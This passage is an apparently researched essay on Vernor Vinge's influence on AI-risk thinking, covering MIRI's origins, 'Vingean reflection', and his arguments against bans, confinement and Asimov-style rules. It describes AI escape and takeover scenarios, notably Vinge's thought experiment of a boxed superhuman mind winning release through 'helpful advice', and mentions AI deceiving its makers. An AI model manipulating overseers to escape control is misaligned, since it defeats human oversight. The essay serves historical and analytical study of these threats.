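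The Blight is closest to what people on these forums worry about. The researchers who wake it from an old archive wrongly believe that they can study it in isolation and shut it off if necessary. As the post notes, it then spreads along ordinary communication channels, takes over whoever is in authority on each world, and offers its subjects some rewards. In the novel, higher minds that care about the worlds below help to stop it, but according to the post there is little reason to expect such help in reality. When Vinge was writing in the early 1990s, a computer that escapes its makers was already a stock figure. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), one uses its nuclear missiles to take control of the world.

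### The Singularity Institute

What people wrote about Vinge during his lifetime is a better guide to his influence on the field than what they wrote after his death, because they had less reason to be generous. In 1998 Robin Hanson hosted an online debate about Vinge's idea, and the participants included More and Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who was still a graduate student. Bostrom later wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that did most to bring AI risk to a wide readership. No organisation was devoted to the subject in 1998, but two people who would later lead much of the discussion were arguing over a text by Vinge.

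The first such organisation took its name from Vinge's word "singularity". *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, records that Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. This looks like the strongest evidence that Vinge was a founder, but the institute's original purpose was to bring superhuman AI about sooner. Over the next few years Yudkowsky came to regard such AI as a danger, and the institute changed course with him. The three founders therefore chose the name out of hope, and the worry came later from Yudkowsky's own thinking.

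The institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The LessWrong memorial's author last met Vinge at one of these summits. In December 2012 Singularity University, a Californian company that teaches executives and entrepreneurs about new technology, bought the conference, and the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organizations.

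MIRI (2013) announced that the Singularity Institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, citing market research in which researchers said they might feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded narrow or "partisan". The institute was also moving towards technical work, having handed its training in rational thinking to a separate organisation. The announcement does not criticise the idea of a singularity, but a LessWrong commenter in *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence* welcomed the change because the word "has pretty much lost its meaning". Vinge stayed on good terms with those who kept the word, and gave a talk on group minds at Singularity University in 2012.

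In his 2007 essay "Three Major Singularity Schools", Yudkowsky complained that people were conflating three separate ideas: Kurzweil's claim that technological change accelerates along a predictable curve, Vinge's claim that nobody can see past the arrival of minds smarter than ours, and I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky and his institute worked on the intelligence explosion. He treated Vinge with respect, as the author of a distinct and important claim, but not as the source of the problem he was working on.

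### Vingean reflection

Within two years of dropping Vinge's term "singularity" from its name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) named a research problem after him. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) listed four topics in the design of reliable AI systems. The last was "Vingean reflection", the study of how to reason dependably about agents more intelligent than oneself. They followed it with a separate report on Vingean reflection, announced in January 2015 (MIRI, *New report*, 2015). The report's abstract described human-level machine intelligence as "in the domain of futurism".

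An AI that can build a better version of itself should first make sure that the new version will pursue the same goals. But it cannot work out in detail what the new version will do, because if it could, it would already be as clever. Fallenstein and Soares called this the Vingean principle. The AI's reasoning about its successor therefore has to be abstract.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains the principle with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Arbital was a site that Yudkowsky helped to start for explaining mathematics and AI alignment. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted them. They were still more confident that it would win than that it would make any particular move, because they knew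 it would try to win and had good reason to think it would succeed against nearly anyone. In LessWrong's *Vingean reflection*, which uses the same example, the programmers decided to run Deep Blue without being able to picture how the game would go.

Arbital adds a second player, RandomBlue, to show how odd this is. Suppose that Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and a spectator with no idea which it will choose gives each a 5% chance. RandomBlue picks its move at random using the spectator's probabilities. The spectator then has the same expectations about both players' next moves, but expects that Deep Blue will probably win and that RandomBlue will certainly lose to anyone competent. The spectator's belief about who will win is therefore not contained in the beliefs about the separate moves.

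A surprising move also means something different from each player. Deep Blue estimates how likely each possible move *x* is to lead to a win, EU[*x*], and plays the move with the highest estimate. If the spectator expected *x* and Deep Blue plays *z*, then EU[*z*] must be greater than EU[*x*], so *z* is probably stronger than the spectator realised, and the opponent's prospects have just got worse. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it has probably drawn a bad one, and the opponent can relax.

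Turning this into a theory of AI design proved hard. In the standard model of a rational agent, expected utility maximisation, the agent weighs the possible consequences of each available action by their probability and takes the action with the best average outcome. MIRI argued that this model does not reflect the Vingean principle, because an agent that had to evaluate every choice its successor might face would need to be as clever as the successor.

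Fallenstein and Soares therefore reviewed work on agents that use formal proofs. Such an agent tries to prove a general statement, for instance that its successor will take only actions it has first shown to be safe, without having to list those actions. But Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove that everything it proves is true, so an agent cannot simply trust a successor that reasons by the same rules. Fallenstein and Soares admitted that real systems would be unlikely to rely entirely on proofs, and offered the approach as the best available model of abstract reasoning.

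The name is better evidence about Vinge than any tribute in the 2024 discussion, because researchers chose it for a technical problem and kept using it. Arbital's page opens with Vinge's note about John Campbell's rejection letter and traces the idea to that, not to his forecast for NASA. The researchers drew on a difficulty Vinge faced as a novelist, which supports Noah Smith's view that much of his influence came from his fiction.

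They also disagreed with him, and the problem that carries his name is partly a correction of his best-known claim. Vinge told Kelly in 1995 that things would be "completely unknowable" after the singularity. Arbital states that its principle "rejects the claim that we are epistemically helpless" about minds smarter than ours, and the Deep Blue example is meant to show that a spectator can know a good deal. Vinge's more cautious wording of 2005, "less knowable", is easy to reconcile with that example.

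Soares and Fallenstein also drew on other writers. A footnote in their agenda gives a short history of self-improving AI, from the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, to Good's 1965 paper and then Bostrom, but it doesn't mention Vinge. They took the argument that nearly any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire more resources from a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, and they cited Bostrom on the danger that an AI would deceive its makers. This weakens Smith's claim on Noahpinion that Vinge's own extrapolations "form the basis of basically all of our thinking" about the singularity. They were the basis of much of the excitement and of one research problem, but the arguments for why a superhuman machine would be dangerous by default mostly came from others.

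### Histories that begin with other people

One commenter under Sotala's post was surprised to learn that von Neumann had discussed the singularity before Vinge. The commenter added that Norbert Wiener had also written about it, and found it curious that the concept "slept for so long".

Vinge was not the first to raise the concern about AI risk. Alan Turing, in a 1951 talk called "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", expected that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and at some stage take control. Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in *Science* in 1960 that people who start a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure that it has the purpose they really want. Good added the idea of a runaway increase in machine intelligence in 1965, when Vinge was 20. Together, these works contained much of the modern concern, including loss of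 control and badly chosen goals.

But Turing's talk remained unpublished until the 1990s, and neither Wiener nor Good left followers who made the danger their life's work. Several of the people who later did so had read Vinge. A history of how organisations devoted to AI risk came to exist, and why the first was called the Singularity Institute, would have to mention him by the 1990s at the latest. He is a founder only in this second sense, and he shares the role with Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who built the institutions and worked out most of the arguments.

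In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, two critics of the field, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, traced the race to build artificial general intelligence back to early twentieth-century eugenics. They grouped the movements in between under the acronym TESCREAL, in which the T stands for transhumanism and the S for singularitarianism, a word derived from Vinge's "singularity". In their view, people who fear superhuman AI and people who long for it belong to the same tradition.

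More's reading dates and the early history of the Singularity Institute both support the last part. Yudkowsky, for one, started out wanting the singularity and later feared it. Critics can also quote Vinge's essay, which lists improving the natural human intellect by biological means as one of four routes to superhuman intelligence, although Vinge wrote much more about networks. This shared history is a poorer guide to whether the fear is justified. Turing and Wiener reached it without any help from transhumanists, and so, much later, did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI, who both signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

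In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, an astrophysicist turned science writer, argued that Silicon Valley's favourite futures, such as superintelligent machines and space colonies, have little evidence behind them and draw heavily on science fiction. Vinge seems to fit that argument well, as a novelist whose readers went on to found research institutes. He was also a computer scientist who presented his forecast at a NASA symposium, listed reasons why it might fail, and six years later published a novel about a civilisation in which it had failed.

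## Did Vinge warn about AI or welcome it?

Tributes also differed on how Vinge felt about the future he predicted. Popular Science used its headline to describe him as an author who "warned" of the singularity, while CoinDesk's columnist called him "an eternal optimist" and found his optimism infectious.

The optimistic version goes back to David Brin, who had put it more carefully. In the tribute that File 770 quoted, he wrote that some people had accused Vinge of the "grievous sin" of optimism. Brin defended the fiction, saying it often showed people solving one problem and then running into a new one. He also recalled a question Vinge liked to ask, which suggests he expected trouble after success: "What if we succeed? Do you think that will be the end of it?" CoinDesk's columnist ended with the same passage, just after suggesting that Vinge might have called technology a tool and a means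 to an end, although Vinge had written that a superhuman machine would not be humankind's tool.

### Why he thought bans would fail

Vinge began the part of the 1993 essay headed "Can the Singularity be Avoided?" with "Well, maybe it won't happen at all". The philosopher John Searle had argued that running a program is not enough to produce understanding, and the physicist Roger Penrose that human thought does something no computer can. If either was right, Vinge wrote, nothing would ever "wake up", and people would have very powerful hardware but no further progress. He thought this was possible, but less likely than not.

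Vinge was much surer that governments could not prevent the Singularity. "But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," he wrote, even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that advances in automation bring "economic, military, even artistic" advantages, so laws or customs against them only ensure that "someone else will get them first". He mentioned Frank Herbert's *Dune*, in which people have outlawed thinking machines, as a fictional example of a ban that works.

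This is a strong argument against a ban in one country, since that country's rivals would carry on. It is weaker in the case Vinge raised, where all governments are frightened. Then the "someone else" has to be a group working in secret or a government that is cheating. How far either could get depends on how much equipment the work needs and how easily inspectors could find that equipment. Vinge did not discuss inspection. He seems to have pictured research that many people could do in many places, which was fair in 1993. That picture fits less well now that the leading companies train models in very large data centres, though it would fit again if better methods made the data centres unnecessary.

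### Confinement and built-in rules

Even if nobody can prevent superhuman machines, people might be able to control them. The engineer Eric Drexler, who made nanotechnology famous, had proposed in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that people could physically confine such machines or bind them with rules, then examine their results and use them safely. Vinge thought neither method would work, for a different reason in each case.

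Vinge called confining a superhuman machine "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, a year in the house takes about half a minute outside. Given some years to plan, Vinge wrote, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set you free. The masters built the machine for its advice and would let it out by following some of it, but if they ignored all of it, they would have no reason to run the machine. The prisoner in this example is only what Vinge called weakly superhuman, a human-level mind running fast.

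The thought experiment assumes that the machine runs continuously and remembers everything. Vinge did not consider masters who run it for a second at a time and wipe its memory in between. They would be much safer, but they would also get less out of the machine, so his argument about rules would apply.

His example of built-in rules was Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which begin by forbidding a robot to harm a human being. Vinge thought that rules "strict enough to be safe" would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous kind. Alignment researchers now call this loss of performance the alignment tax. Vinge's objection was that people would not settle for a safe machine while somebody else had a better one, not that a safe machine was impossible. His pessimism about rules therefore depends on his pessimism about bans, because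 if developers could all agree to accept the loss, the weaker and safer machine would be good enough.

In the same paragraph, Vinge called Asimov's dream "a wonderful one". He imagined a willing slave a thousand times more capable than its owner, which could satisfy every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. The universe would be "filled with benevolent gods", and one of his own wishes, he wrote, might be to become one of them. None of the optimists quoted this passage, though it supports their case better than the one CoinDesk's columnist chose.

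### Extinction and what might be worse

Vinge then wrote that the period after the singularity could be "pretty bad". He named the "physical extinction of the human race" as one possibility, though perhaps not the scariest. He thought a world run by superhuman minds would still use minds of about human ability as components of larger systems. Some might do nothing but process signals and be "more like whales than humans". Others might be very like us, but with a single-minded dedication that "would put them in a mental hospital in our era". Six years later he gave much the same condition to the enslaved specialists of *A Deepness in the Sky*.

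Vinge said little about why a superhuman mind would harm people. He reasoned from how humans treat animals, and he repeated Drexler's suggestion that governments with such technology might decide they no longer needed citizens. His one hopeful thought here was a rule he remembered from I. J. Good: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He found it wonderful, but most of his friends did not believe it, because it is hard to say what the superior gains. Presumably a powerful mind might follow the rule in case it met a more powerful one, but Vinge did not count on that.

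The words that CoinDesk's columnist quoted come next. Vinge had just repeated that nobody can prevent the singularity. "And yet ... we are the initiators," he wrote. "Even the largest avalanche is triggered by small things." He said people have the "freedom to establish initial conditions" and so can make things happen "in ways that are less inimical than others". The columnist left out the avalanche and stopped at "initial conditions", which makes the quote sound like an invitation to build things. Vinge was talking about making a disaster less bad, and he admitted that the right nudge might not be clear.

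Popular Science had the opposite problem, a good headline with little to support it. The article quotes the forecast of superhuman intelligence, the end of the human era and the comparison with the rise of human life, but readers can't tell from these whether the change would be bad. The end of the human era could mean that people become something better, which was one of the outcomes Vinge hoped for. The article omits the passages on extinction, confinement and rules, which would have justified the word "warned".

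### Intelligence amplification

Vinge wrote that he had hoped intelligence amplification, which at least lets humans take part, would yield "some clearly safer approaches to the Singularity". But after reviewing his own list of projects, he was sure only that people should consider them and that they "may give us more options".

One of Vinge's informal readers had pointed out that amplifying individuals' intelligence "creates a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that evolution has taught humans to treat competition as deadly, so an amplified human could be more dangerous than a machine built from scratch, which might turn out kinder than a mind "based on fang and talon".

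Later readers have often dropped these doubts. *The Singularity Warfare* (2025), a paper on the future of war that dates the essay to 1983, describes intelligence amplification as the alternative Vinge proposed to reduce the risk of a bad outcome. He hoped it would do so when he started writing, but that was not quite his conclusion.

In his September 2005 talk, Vinge argued that intelligence amplification could help researchers keep up as events neared the runaway. It might not slow the transition, but some thoughtful people would still be involved in it. He also reported an objection from his friend Mike Gannis, who thought that machines might be much less destructive than creatures with "millions of years of bloody baggage". If people were going to turn themselves into gods anyway, Gannis would trust only himself to go first. Vinge accepted everything but the last part. As precautions,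 he suggested encouraging public research, since nobody could ban secret military research, and spreading the benefits to as many people as possible. In his 2010 talk, he still did not think that extreme amplification would be "especially safe" if it came abruptly, because humans are "naturally bloody-minded".

### Beyond good and evil

At the end of the 1993 essay, Vinge imagined a good outcome. Humans would become their own successors and treat those who stayed behind kindly, and people could live as long as the universe lasted. He found even this intimidating. A mind that never grew would, after a few thousand years, look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person", while one that grew would eventually have little in common with the person it had been. Minds that could copy and merge parts of themselves would also undermine the idea of a separate self.

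Vinge wrote that from one angle this future "fits many of our happiest dreams", but that from another it looked a lot like his worst case. As for which view was right, he wrote that the new era was "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil". He thought that frame assumes separate minds that change little and can tell one another very little.

This is the closest the essay comes to a direct answer about his attitude, and it is not very satisfying. It may be true of a world of merging minds, but it does not apply to extinction, which people can judge with the morality they have. Vinge does not seem to have been satisfied with it either. If the LessWrong memorial is accurate about his classroom talk, he was trying in about 2009 to work out how to tell a good superhuman being from a bad one.

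Earlier in the essay he had been more candid about his unease, writing that "for all my rampant technological optimism", he would sometimes be more comfortable looking at these events from a thousand years away "instead of twenty".

### The 1997 interview

In his tribute to Vinge, Max More quoted at length from an interview that his wife, the designer and transhumanist Natasha Vita-More, conducted with Vinge in San Diego in 1997. She asked whether people should push the singularity along or try to prevent it, and Vinge recommended neither. He said that preventing it by law or public disapproval was "essentially futile", and that the only sure result would be that "the law passers and the abstainers will be the losers". He also doubted that a crash government programme would beat "a myriad of independent researchers", because governments had previously spent large sums trying to force technology,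 with poor results.

He also told her that the singularity was not certain, and called it only "one of the more plausible scenarios". He gave his window as 2004 to 2030. The essay's window starts in 2005, so 2004 was probably a slip.

The passages More chose contain almost nothing about danger. In the liveliest, about art, Vinge said that before writing was invented, nearly every insight was new to the people who had it, whereas artists today know what others have done. The first minds beyond the human level would experience that newness again, since "Homer or da Vinci or Shakespeare" could not already have done anything that took greater than human ability. A reader who knew Vinge only from this interview would think he was looking forward to such minds. But Vita-More had asked him about creativity, which probably accounts for some of the cheerfulness.

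### How fast it would happen

Over the next decade, Vinge increasingly tied his hopes and fears to the speed of the takeoff. He annotated the essay in 2003, and *The Transhumanist Reader* reprinted it with the notes in 2013. The notes distinguish a hard takeoff, in which control passes to superhuman minds within a few hundred hours, from a soft takeoff, which takes decades or even more than a century. A soft takeoff would leave time for planning and careful experiments. A hard one would be like the avalanches of the 1993 text. Its "most nightmarish form" would come from an arms race between two countries with rival projects. The equivalent of decades of spying might take place in the last few hours, with people giving up "all human control and judgment" to some very destructive goals.

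In a 2005 talk, Vinge titled a slide "Hard takeoff as a Very Bad Thing" and listed ways one might start, including an innocent experiment, a marketing coup and the climax of an arms race. On the same slide he wrote that there were "many reasons to be hopeful" if the takeoff was soft. By then he counted a transition of a few years as soft.

In an interview with David Orban on 31 March 2008, Vinge explained why he took the possibility of a very fast rise of superhuman intelligence seriously, although most of his friends thought it terribly unlikely. He drew his usual analogy with the rise of humans. To other animals, he said, Stone Age hunters must have seemed impossibly quick to adapt, and a mind that far above ours might have the same advantage over us. He also cited the Slammer worm, a program that spread by itself across the internet in 2003 and, as he recalled, reached nearly every machine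 it could infect within about 20 minutes. If superhuman intelligence started on a network, he thought, its rise might be something that "would happen in an afternoon". He called this prospect "very scary" and stressed that he was not advocating it.

Orban suggested that clumsy politicians might try to suppress AI research and only push it elsewhere. Vinge agreed, saying that suppression almost never succeeds and tends to leave a technology to the military or other elites, with the planning done by "self-appointed experts who are often self-selected for incompetence". He was wary of planning in general because nobody knows which developments are the most dangerous, and this could reduce some people to "quivering inaction" and turn others into fanatics. He preferred to rely on the hundreds of millions of people on the internet, whom he considered nearly all well-meaning and, as a group, wiser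 than any elite.

This is probably Vinge at his most optimistic, though about people rather than machines. But a large, well-meaning public that can advise on a change that takes twenty years would not have time to advise on one that takes a hundred hours, which Vinge had just said he could not rule out. He also did not explain how the public would get a company or an army to listen.

Vinge sounded both gloomy and hopeful about AI within single texts, and his attitude did not shift steadily from fear to hope or back. Some of the variation reflects who was asking, but he consistently wanted a slow transition.

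### The danger of a future without it

On 15 February 2007, Vinge gave a talk titled *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* in a series of seminars on long-term thinking. Despite the title, he wrote in his notes for the talk that he still considered the singularity the most likely "non-catastrophic outcome for our near future" (Vinge, 2007). He thought that a good science-fiction writer should also consider the alternatives.

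Vinge's main explanation for why the singularity might not happen was software. In his 2003 notes he had called this the strongest argument against the singularity, because people might build powerful enough hardware and still be unable to "organize the parts to behave in a superhuman way". He half-jokingly proposed a law that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware, so each thousandfold increase in computer speed would add the same fixed amount to what programs can do. In the 2007 version, big software projects fail more and more spectacularly, customers stop wanting faster chips, and manufacturers stop improving them. By 2040, old nerds in retirement homes are asking where the singularity is.

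He then described three futures for a humanity that never gets past this point:

- **A Return to MADness.** MAD stands for mutually assured destruction, the threat by which nuclear powers deter one another. Environmental stress brings the old standoff back, and a full-scale war follows.
- **The Golden Age.** Population declines peacefully, everyone ends up with a high standard of living, and people who stay young for centuries take a long view.
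- **The Wheel of Time.** Disasters bring civilisation down again and again, and it recovers, unless one of them kills everybody.

Vinge feared that the Wheel of Time was "much more plausible than The Golden Age". He thought the best protection was self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, so that one disaster could not reach everyone. He therefore wanted people to reject any big human spaceflight programme that did not first aim to make launches at least ten times cheaper.

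Neither side in the tributes mentioned this talk, though it contains the best reason Vinge gave for hoping that the singularity would come. He thought that without it humanity was in serious danger from its own weapons and from nature. Someone who believes that can welcome a very risky change, as a patient might accept a dangerous operation. But that choice depends on how the risks with and without the singularity compare, and Vinge did not estimate them. His phrase "non-catastrophic" leaves open how likely the singularity was to go badly, and in 2005 he had written that it "itself could be catastrophic".

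In 2010 Vinge argued that superhuman minds might have a reason to keep people around. He was replying to the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had warned in a 2000 essay for *Wired* that the future might not need humans. Vinge reasoned that disasters can happen to any kind of being, and that ordinary humans, who can survive without advanced machinery, would be "the all-purpose backup". This is an ingenious reason to preserve some humans, but a small population could be enough, and it gives no reason to put them in charge.

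### Vinge and the argument over slowing AI

In the autumn of 2026, the mathematician Klainerman brought Vinge into a public dispute about stopping AI research. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) describes how the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon accused AI companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, in posts on X that drew more than 170 million views within days. Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development of frontier models. Klainerman expects a moralising movement to grow out of this and demand a complete halt. He places the "true origin" of its central fear, expressed in the extinction warning that AI company heads signed in 2023, in Vinge's 1983 column.

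Klainerman cites the wrong text, since the sentences he quotes from the column describe a world "far beyond our understanding" and do not mention anyone dying. Vinge raised extinction in the 1993 essay, and Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener had worried about losing control of machines decades before either text. Klainerman also doubts that AI can improve itself without people. He compares this to trying to make life in a laboratory, where chemists can produce many of the parts but cannot get them to sustain one another. Vinge made a similar objection to his own forecast in 2003, when he doubted that people could organise the parts. METR found that AI help was already speeding up Anthropic's research, which counts against the strongest versions of both doubts, though METR measured people and AI working together.

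Vinge's views don't fully support any side of this debate. People who want to halt AI can cite his warnings about extinction and his doubts that confinement or rules would keep it safe, but he also thought that laws against the research would fail. That last view helps those who want to go faster, though they would have to explain away his doubts about crash government programmes and his fear of a race between two countries. He is probably closest to those who want to slow AI down without stopping it, since he hoped for a slower transition. But he expected to achieve it through openness and amplified human intelligence, and he never worked out how rivals might successfully agree to slow down.

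Vinge's belief that nobody can stop AI may have contributed to the race to build it. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace a style of argument from Vinge through Kurzweil to the heads of today's AI companies. They credit Vinge with the first published claim, in 1983, that the singularity was inevitable, and note that in 1993 he added human competitiveness to his reasons. They argue that believing AI will transform society creates pressure to get there first, so the belief partly brings about the race it predicts.

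Accounts that present Vinge as certain the singularity would happen overstate his view. They have some grounds, since he wrote in 1993 that it was "an inevitable consequence" of competitiveness and technology. But he introduced that claim with an "if", and four years later he told Vita-More that the event was not a certainty. He considered it inevitable only that people would build superhuman intelligence if they could.

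Their point about the race is harder to answer. A government that expects its rivals to ignore any agreement has little reason to sign one, and "if it can happen, it will" encourages that expectation. Vinge could have replied that the advantage of building AI is real, so rivals would be tempted even if nobody had told them the race was unstoppable. Since both the expectation and the advantage can drive the race, an agreement to slow AI would have to let each side check that the others were complying and reduce what they could gain by cheating.
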